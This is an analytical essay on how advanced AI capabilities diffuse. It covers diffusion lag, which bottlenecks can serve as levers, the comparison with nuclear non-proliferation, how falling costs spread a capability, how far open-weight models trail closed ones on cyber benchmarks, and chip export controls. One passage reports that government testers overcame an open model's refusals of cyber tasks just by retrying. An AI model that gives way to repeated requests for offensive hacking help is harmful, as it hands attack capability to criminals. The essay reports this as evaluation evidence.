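# Slowing or steering the spread of advanced AI: bottlenecks, rogue actors and AI imperialism

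## What it means for advanced AI to spread, and what makes a bottleneck a lever

The diffusion of advanced AI is the spread of AI capabilities from the organisations that first develop them to other firms, states and individuals. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, known as the frontier. Other actors usually reach the same capability later, after a delay called the diffusion lag. This lag may be zero for a paying customer and several years for a government that wants to build its own system. Because the same capabilities can serve medicine, business, crime and war, governments and developers have tried to lengthen the lag for some groups and shorten it for others, for instance by restricting exports of specialised chips or by vetting customers.

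In November 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds security flaws in software and works out how to exploit them. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classed as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* explains that such exploits can let a user with no special rights take full control of a machine. The same list of flaws can help maintainers repair the software or attackers break into it. OpenAI released the model only to a small group of vetted customers.

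The spread of advanced AI concerns who else will gain these capabilities, how soon, and who has any say in it. Tests of other models from the same year seem to conflict on how far downloadable models trail restricted ones at hacking. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, set several models to break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, another restricted model, reached about 81% of the objectives. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone may download, reached 73%. On those figures, restricting a model does very little to keep its capabilities from others. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American government institutes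 that test AI models found Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber work.

These results concern different models and, probably more importantly, different tasks. The institutes' exploit test used 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, and Kimi K3 failed at the test's hardest levels. Even in the Vals test, the gap widened in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached 21. So no single number describes how far "China" or "open models" lag behind, because the lag depends on which capability is meant, and for whom.

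### Building, access and use

Writers on the subject use "diffusion" for the spread of at least three things: the ability to build a system, access to a system someone else built, and productive use, meaning firms and public bodies get more or better work done with it. These do not always spread together.

In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which organisations could use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, before everyone else. The model can find software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, largely unaided. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Chinese firms could not use any of the American models of that period and relied on less advanced domestic ones. China could build its own models but lacked access to the American ones. Many countries are in the opposite position, because none of their companies train frontier models but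 their residents can open an account with an American developer soon after a release.

Productive use is a further step, and often a slow one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is integrated into widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or national security. They note that sector-wide productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. They also cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, as a reason to doubt that AI will take as long.

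That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the figure of a hundred million users measures access, while the decades of electrification measure how long output took to respond. A country could sign up for AI services at record speed and still wait a generation for its firms to reorganise around them. Sarma and colleagues also mention, more briefly, that sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment. This is conjecture, but it seems the better reason to expect a shorter wait.

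The distinction matters because people fear different things about diffusion. A criminal needs access to a good enough system, perhaps only once. A government that worries about depending on a foreign supplier wants to be able to build its own systems or, failing that, to have access that nobody can cut off, and it needs enough productive use to make the access worth having. On timing, Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that safety measures should respond to what systems can do, since a dangerous capability can have consequences before wide deployment, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic change.

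### How a capability travels

Capabilities reach new actors through five main channels.

- With a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send requests, which it can monitor, limit or refuse.
- With open weights, the developer publishes the model itself, and anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy and alter it.
- In a theft, an intruder or an insider copies weights or research secrets that the developer meant to keep.
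- By training on another model's outputs, which engineers call distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and teaches its own model to imitate them.
- In independent reproduction, a developer with its own chips, data and staff arrives at the same capability, usually with some help from published research.

Advanced AI can spread as access to a model, a copy of it, or the ability to build one. A hosted service gives only access, which the developer can end. Open weights give a permanent working copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what a developer permanently gives up on release, including the ability to detect misuse, control who uses the model and withdraw it. But downloading a model does not teach someone how to train its successor. Independent reproduction does spread the ability to build. Distillation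 falls in between, since the imitator needs a stronger model to imitate. According to NDTV, OpenAI has told reporters that it sees more attempts by groups to distil its models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does poorly on exploits. If so, copying a model's answers transfers the hardest skill less fully than other skills.

Closing a channel therefore delays an actor only by the difference between that channel and the next best one. The Chinese firms excluded from Project Glasswing used worse AI instead, so the exclusion could have set them back by no more than the gap between that AI and what the project offered.

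### What makes a bottleneck a lever

A bottleneck is a scarce input or step that an actor must have to build, obtain or use a capability. A lever is a bottleneck that an identifiable party can deliberately open to some actors and close to others.

Many bottlenecks are not levers. American factories had to reorganise before they could benefit much from electricity, and this was a stubborn bottleneck that no ministry or company controlled. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give a military example from work by Andrea and Mauro Gilli. The knowledge of how to make stealth fighters has built up in the collective memory of the American military, and rivals cannot get it by buying licences, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. Such knowledge slows diffusion without anyone deciding to slow it. Its owner would also find it hard to pass on quickly to an ally, so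 it is a poor tool for steering.

Governments use the word "strategic" very freely, and Ding and Dafoe wanted to establish which goods deserve it. In one of their categories, "dependency-strategic" goods, supply is concentrated and substitutes are few, so an adversary could plausibly cut a country off. Those two conditions are a natural starting point for judging whether a bottleneck can serve as a lever, though the cases they collect show that both are more complicated than they sound.

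A specific item may have few suppliers, but a whole category rarely does. In 1986 the US government designated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on exports from Japan and elsewhere. Yet many standard machine tools had makers in several countries, and Japan dominated American imports only in certain sub-sectors, such as grinders for ceramics. The limits also held back new European suppliers that were reducing American dependence on Japan. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by treating all computing power as a bottleneck because a particular generation of chip may have one supplier, even though computing power as a whole has countless suppliers.

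Whether a good has an easy substitute depends largely on how soon the substitute can be ready. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British navy cut off the shipments, but Germany replaced them with synthetic nitrogen. Without it, Ding and Dafoe remark, Germany might have lost the war much earlier. By contrast, when the American apparel company Avtex announced its closure in 1988, it turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets. Other fibres could have done the job, but adapting and certifying them would have taken longer than the remaining supply would have lasted.

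For an input to work as a lever, users must depend on it, and its holder must know, at least roughly, who has it and what they do with it. Otherwise it will leak to the people the holder meant to exclude. The input must also remain necessary as technology improves. An input that is indispensable this year can be unnecessary in three years if engineers learn to get the same result with less of it, and the cost of reaching a given AI capability does tend to fall. A lever also lasts longer if users need a continuing supply. Industrial economies burn so much oil that they can hardly stockpile enough, so exporters can threaten a cut-off again and again, whereas a state that already has a nuclear weapon does not need to buy it again each year.

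The remaining test is selectivity, which means that a bottleneck can be used to exclude some actors and not others. Ding and Dafoe give the example of a natural disaster that disrupts the oil supply of two warring countries about equally. Both suffer, but neither gains an advantage over the other. Similarly, a shortage of chips or electricity that hit every AI developer equally would slow the spread of AI without steering it.

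### Enriched uranium and published software

Enriched uranium passes most of these tests. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. A bomb needs either enriched uranium or plutonium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, observe that few states have had the means to enrich uranium, or to extract plutonium from spent fuel, on an industrial scale. It is relatively easy to notice when reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists move across borders. Controls can also be highly selective, because nuclear technology has a fairly hard line between peaceful and military use. The United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries under which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors, so it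 can generate electricity while staying some distance from a bomb.

Fissile material is a bottleneck with mixed durability. Nothing suggests that future bomb designers will manage without it, but states can learn to enrich uranium themselves. When the United States and Israel struck Iran's sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, Iran already had its own centrifuges, and foreign suppliers could no longer stop it by refusing to sell.

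Once a developer puts a model's weights on a public website, nearly every advantage of this kind disappears. Anyone who downloads a copy can share it and run it on private systems where, as AISI points out, nobody can monitor it. The only remaining safeguards are inside the model, and they are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it restrains law-abiding companies rather than the criminals it most needs to stop. Even if the best published model has no equal among free alternatives for a while, its publisher has no power over anyone because it cannot take the model back. Only the hardware needed to run the model is left to control, and Mediafax reports that Vals put the processing cost of one intrusion attempt with DeepSeek at two to three dollars.

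When the same software is offered only as a hosted service, its one supplier can monitor use and refuse access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards suited to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specially trained models for authorised security testing. Access to restricted models seems to bring some benefit. According to a summary of the Glasswing study reprinted by Mediafax, the gain for 13 American firms with access was about 120% more disclosed flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms. The gain was only about 40% when compared with 26 large firms from outside China, and some of that may reflect which firms Anthropic picked to participate.

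Hosted access limits the spread of a capability only until another developer releases an equally good model for download. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading downloadable models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others have called for an international AI regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is central to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Whether that makes sense depends on whether advanced AI requires something that can be controlled the way enriched uranium can.

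Klyman and Piliero acknowledge one similarity between AI and nuclear technology, which is that both rest on a defined process with finite physical inputs. Advanced chips are to a large AI model roughly what fissile material is to a bomb, and they estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. They think the comparison fails in other respects. AI has no equivalent of the line between a power reactor and a weapons programme, because the system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Software is far easier to copy and move than centrifuges. Governments also do not hold the technology; in 2023 they built two notable machine-learning models, while firms built 51.

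AI does seem to lack a clear line between civilian and military uses, and OpenAI's Daybreak tiers support this. OpenAI has not found a way to separate a dangerous function from the useful one, as enriching uranium to weapons grade can be separated from running a reactor. A security tester and a criminal hacker want the same exploit. The company therefore sorts its customers instead, and how well this control works depends on how well it knows them.

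In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology for three reasons. First, they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear technology supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and its main geopolitical use is bombs. Second, AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that somebody can restrict access to. Third, AI's strategic value increases gradually as systems improve, whereas even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position.

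Horowitz and Kahn consider chips the closest match to nuclear technology on excludability, but a poor one. They acknowledge that single firms dominate the key steps: TSMC of Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC relies on, and Nvidia leads in design. But they regard this dominance as temporary and cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. They seem to overstate part of the contrast. They describe nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, yet uranium ore turned out to be plentiful and fairly widespread, as Ding and Dafoe mention in a footnote. The industrial process was always the scarce part. Enriched uranium is therefore more like an advanced chip than Horowitz and Kahn suggest in their AI Frontiers essay, since both come from plants that few can build and that a determined state may eventually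 learn to build. The better contrast is in how much of the input a given result requires, which for AI keeps shrinking as methods improve.

Horowitz and Kahn's point about continuous value is strong for economies and armies taken as a whole, but less convincing for a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability regardless of who has it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. For an attacker who needs one working exploit, having it or not is close to binary, even if the underlying progress was smooth. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that a future superintelligence might have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting advantage.

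Both pairs of writers would rather govern conduct than restrict access to the technology. Klyman and Piliero want norms of state behaviour and mandatory risk assessments for companies, though they accept that limits on chips can restrict who builds the most advanced models. Horowitz and Kahn favour standards bodies like those that govern aviation and telecommunications. Yet they concede that export controls give the controlling country time before competitors catch up, and that the policy question is how to use it.

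People disagree about whether such a window is desirable. One argument is that fast spread raises the chance of serious harm by criminals and terrorists, because it gives more people dangerous capabilities before defences are ready. Another is that fast spread makes AI imperialism less likely, where AI imperialism means that a state or firm uses its lead in AI to gain lasting control of other societies without their consent.

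## How quickly a given capability becomes cheap and widely available

Such a window lasts until other actors can afford the same capability, and the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from this example and build a simple model of how falling costs affect the spread of AI.

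### The access effect and the performance effect

Suppose a developer spends i dollars on computing power for a training run. The price of hardware determines how many operations, b, the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance, p, that those operations yield. In symbols, b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Pilz and colleagues call this relationship compute efficiency. Chipmakers keep improving f_h and researchers keep improving f_a, so the same spending buys better performance each year.

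When AI development becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). The same improvement also increases the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect). A capability can therefore spread without shrinking anyone's lead.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor can afford to train one first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can reach. Whether smaller developers are catching up with the leaders is therefore a separate question from how soon they will have X, since they can get X without ever catching up.

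The exception is a task where performance has an upper limit, because everyone else can eventually match the biggest spender. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves little room for improvement.

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is something the model can do, such as solve coding problems. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes some threshold. A steady fall in cost can therefore bring a capability within an actor's reach suddenly.

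The basic model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading companies have greatly increased their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Higher spending widens the leaders' advantage without slowing the access effect. Secrecy slows the access effect because outsiders can't simply copy new methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4, so outsiders had to rediscover its methods or hire people who knew them. Open weights speed up access because recipients don't have to pay to train the model.

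### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes between policies that target the frontier, where training costs keep rising, and policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Once someone has reached a given capability, the cost of reaching it falls every year. Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists is a fixed-capability target, because they need only a system that is good enough.

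Toner shows how different this is from controlling nuclear weapons by imagining that a small nuclear bomb needed less uranium, and less enrichment, each year. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

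A control can work for one target and be useless for the other. Export restrictions on chips may limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of processors that a frontier training run can require, but, as Toner points out, they will not stop somebody from stacking eight processors in a basement.

In Toner's uranium comparison, the recipe for the bomb improves for everybody at once. But an AI developer that finds a cheaper way to train a model can keep it secret for a while, and during that time the cost falls only for that developer. Toner favours limited efforts to delay wide availability, because they lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time in which defences can be built.

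### How long a thousandfold fall takes

Suppose training a model with some capability costs C0 when the capability first appears, and that this cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is C(t) = C0 / r^t, so it falls to a lower cost C after t = ln(C0/C) / ln r years. The second column below shows how long the cost would take to fall from $1 billion to $1 million, roughly the budget of a small company.

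| Yearly fall in cost | $1 billion to $1 million | $1 billion to $10,000 | Delay if a control makes training ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 10.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 6.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 10 months |

The 3-fold rate corresponds to an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024). The 6-fold rate corresponds to a December 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and the 16-fold rate to one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from the same month. Because these estimates are so far apart, r is best treated as uncertain across the whole range.

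The last column applies the same formula to controls that raise training costs. A control that multiplies an actor's training cost by k delays that actor by ln k / ln r years, whatever the original cost was. At the fastest of these rates, a tenfold increase delays the actor by less than a year.

Older figures lie near the bottom of the range. In the ImageNet example, the cost fell about 3.8-fold a year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues also report that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image classification every nine months, and that the performance a dollar of AI hardware buys doubled about every two years. Together, these two trends cut the cost roughly 3.6-fold a year.

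Most of that comes from the algorithms. Epoch AI finds Nvidia's GB300 chip about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016, a gain of only about 1.5-fold a year over some nine years. On the figures above, image classifiers would have become about 2.5 times cheaper to train each year even if chips had stopped improving.

Comparing two language models gives a rough check. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about a sixth as many and scored higher on Epoch's general index, 133 against 126. This implies that the computation needed to match GPT-4 fell at least 2.8-fold a year, before any saving from cheaper hardware. One pair of models is weak evidence, though, and distillation may make a model look more efficient than it is.

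The formula also assumes that r stays constant, which nobody can guarantee over six years. I trust its shape more than any date it produces.

 

An actor that wants to build a model must pay to train it. One that already has the weights, or an account with a developer, pays only to run it, and running costs have fallen even faster than training costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI reports falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and doubts that the fastest will last. The estimates probably differ partly because Epoch tracks the price per token, the small chunk of text by which developers bill their customers, while *The Price of Progress* tracks the total cost of running a test. A newer model can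 be very cheap per token but use many more tokens to reach an answer.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most actors will never train a large model, so for them the diffusion lag ends when another developer publishes one. Epoch measured this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests that developers use to compare models). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest earlier date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

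The four-month lag is better read as the low end of a range, because "not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points also implies a longer lag. According to Epoch, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap corresponds to about seven months of progress.

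AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, by matching each open model to the earlier closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, which is the upper end of AISI's range. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the range suggests, falling below a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released.

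Three other sources provide measurements for comparison. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested both models, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports overall and cyber results separately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figures, from September and October 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

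| Capability and date | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five domains combined, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI |
| General index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Overall, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months | CAISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | leading open models | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
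| Cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag alone range from 3.4 to 6 months here, depending on the test. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's newer figure is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it found on cyber tasks through most of 2025. But Epoch's estimate of the general lag has risen slightly from its October 2025 average of three months, and its October 2026 cyber figure is no shorter than the upper part of AISI's 6 to 10 month range. The cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test building exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, so it may emphasize a skill at which open models are relatively weak.

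All of these lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the level open models have reached now. A defender wants to know how long open models will take to reach today's frontier, and the two periods are equal only if progress is steady. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports a longer lag in the past, when open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on an independent benchmark called WeirdML.

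Some open models need a rack of expensive chips, so it takes longer for their capabilities to reach home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single gaming processor costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. That lag is shorter than the "couple of years" Toner had in mind, though Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks and that the real lag may be somewhat longer. Running thousands of copies also takes far more hardware than running one at home.

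None of these figures can be applied to biology. AISI tested only cyber skills and rules out inferences to anything else. Epoch's general index is an average, and a model can match the frontier in one field while being far behind in another. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes sensitive biological questions, but CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers were correct. Specialised biology tools may not follow the pattern of general models. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Training cost was never much of a barrier for a tool like that, so a lag measured on large language models is of little use for estimating how quickly such tools will spread.

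### From a benchmark lag to a lag in practice

A model that trails the frontier by six months on a benchmark may trail by more in real work, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. When CAISI examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. It was about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which CAISI had fixed in advance and which included non-public tests.

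CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It models the chance that a model solves a task as σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. On individual tests, the gap between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 was wider on CAISI's private software test than on a public set of software repairs. DeepSeek's model solved 74% of the public tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%, while on the private test the figures were 44% and 78%.

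Tuning is a plausible explanation, but private tests may also be harder in some other way or put open models at a disadvantage. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often use outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured host could make an open model look worse than it is. This objection applies less to CAISI, which ran DeepSeek's model on cloud servers it had set up itself and first reproduced one of the company's published scores.

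Long tasks widen the gap because an error at one step can ruin all the later ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on the same 32-step attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Yet Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten.

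A success rate of one in ten would be too low for a company choosing an assistant to handle its accounts, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try again. AISI estimated that one full-length run of the exercise cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. The exercise had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas failed attempts against a real company might alert its defenders. Average scores therefore probably overstate a criminal's lag where retries are cheap and go unnoticed, and understate it where retries are expensive or likely to be noticed.

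There is also evidence that open models can carry out harmful tasks on real software. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Building an attack from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix reveals where the flaw is.

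Open models seem to have become useful to ordinary businesses much later than their benchmark scores implied. DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if the broader judgement is right, open models did not become useful for this kind of work until mid-2026, well over a year after they had seemed close to the frontier.

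Every measured lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their best weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but Epoch's data list the company's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through a hosted service. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but it too offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a hosted service. Neither case shows that the company has given up on open releases. But the leading open models in these tests come from a handful of Chinese developers, and if they stopped publishing their weights, the lag could lengthen abruptly.

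Leading closed developers hold models back too, which means that the true frontier may be further ahead than any public comparison can show.

If open releases stopped, the models already published would still circulate. An outsider without hosted access or stolen weights could get a better model only if some developer could afford to train one. Under the cost formula, a developer with a tenth of the original budget would have to wait between ten months and about two years before it could afford the training, and it would also need to get the chips and learn the methods.

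## Chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest of a developer's inputs for somebody else to withhold. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling computing power, or compute, is a way to govern AI. They compared compute with data, algorithms and talent on four properties, and only compute rated high on any of them; it rated high on all four. Compute is detectable because a big training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a lot of electricity. It is excludable because a seller can keep a physical object from a buyer more easily than anyone can keep an idea secret. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in a few firms.

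Almost three years later, this still describes how companies make chips. It is less accurate about what happens after the first sale, because buyers have smuggled chips on a large scale and rented them to firms that could not have bought them.

### From lithography to electricity

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides production into design, fabrication and packaging. Fabrication depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that use it, after decades of work and billions of dollars of investment. Sastry and colleagues mention claims that older machines could produce high-end chips too, but much less efficiently. ASML's machines are a nearly ideal point of control because they have a single seller and no quick substitute. The main weakness is that a machine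 keeps working after delivery, although its owner still needs ASML's engineers to maintain it.

TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC can refuse an order only if it knows who is behind the design, and a Chinese company can hide this by ordering through an intermediary.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly enough. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory, and TSMC does most of the packaging that joins it to the processor. A government could limit the supply of AI chips by restricting either the memory or the packaging, since a chip without fast memory is of little use for large models.

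Chip design has changed most since 2024, when Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Google's TPU chips are now a serious alternative. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s (an Nvidia chip, first sold in 2022, that analysts use as a unit of computing power). No single company can now cut a customer off from good designs. But the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, are all American, so the US government still has authority over all of them.

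Most finished chips go into American data centres. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China made itself. Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

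Electricity, the last step, is a bottleneck, but restricting it is a poor way to slow or steer the spread of AI because it has countless producers and no foreign government can switch off a Chinese power station. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China matches or beats the United States in access to energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips.

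### Shortages and controls

Hardware shortages were much of what held AI developers back in 2026. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but a far smaller share of leading-edge fabrication. Memory and packaging were therefore the bottlenecks. williamdavid's *The AI Hardware Primer* reports that TSMC's chief executive called packaging capacity "so tight it is limiting my customers' growth".

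This kind of shortage slows everyone who needs chips, but not equally, because suppliers serve the customers with the largest orders first. A small developer in India or Britain may wait longer than a large company in California. Slow connections to the electricity grid also delay anyone building in the affected areas. Neither kind of delay depends on whether the user is a hospital, a rival army or a gang of extortionists.

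Export controls affect which buyers have to wait for chips. During a shortage, they cost manufacturers little, because a company barred from selling to one country can sell the same chips to another buyer. But scarcity also raises black-market prices. Smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the maker's price, which gives intermediaries a strong reason to keep smuggling them.

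### American controls since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, later said the aim was to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Nvidia responded to the restrictions by designing chips that fell just below the performance thresholds. A year after the first rules, the government lowered the thresholds to cover those chips and extended the rules to the Middle East and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

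The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, such as Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. In December 2024, the US government widened the rule and placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, which extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Singapore, faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s' worth of chips through 2027, though approved data-centre operators could exceed it. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. The framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

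The framework was the most ambitious attempt so far to decide who would have large amounts of compute. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. For the next eighteen months, buyers in much of Southeast Asia could get advanced chips without a licence. Reuters reports that data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to import.

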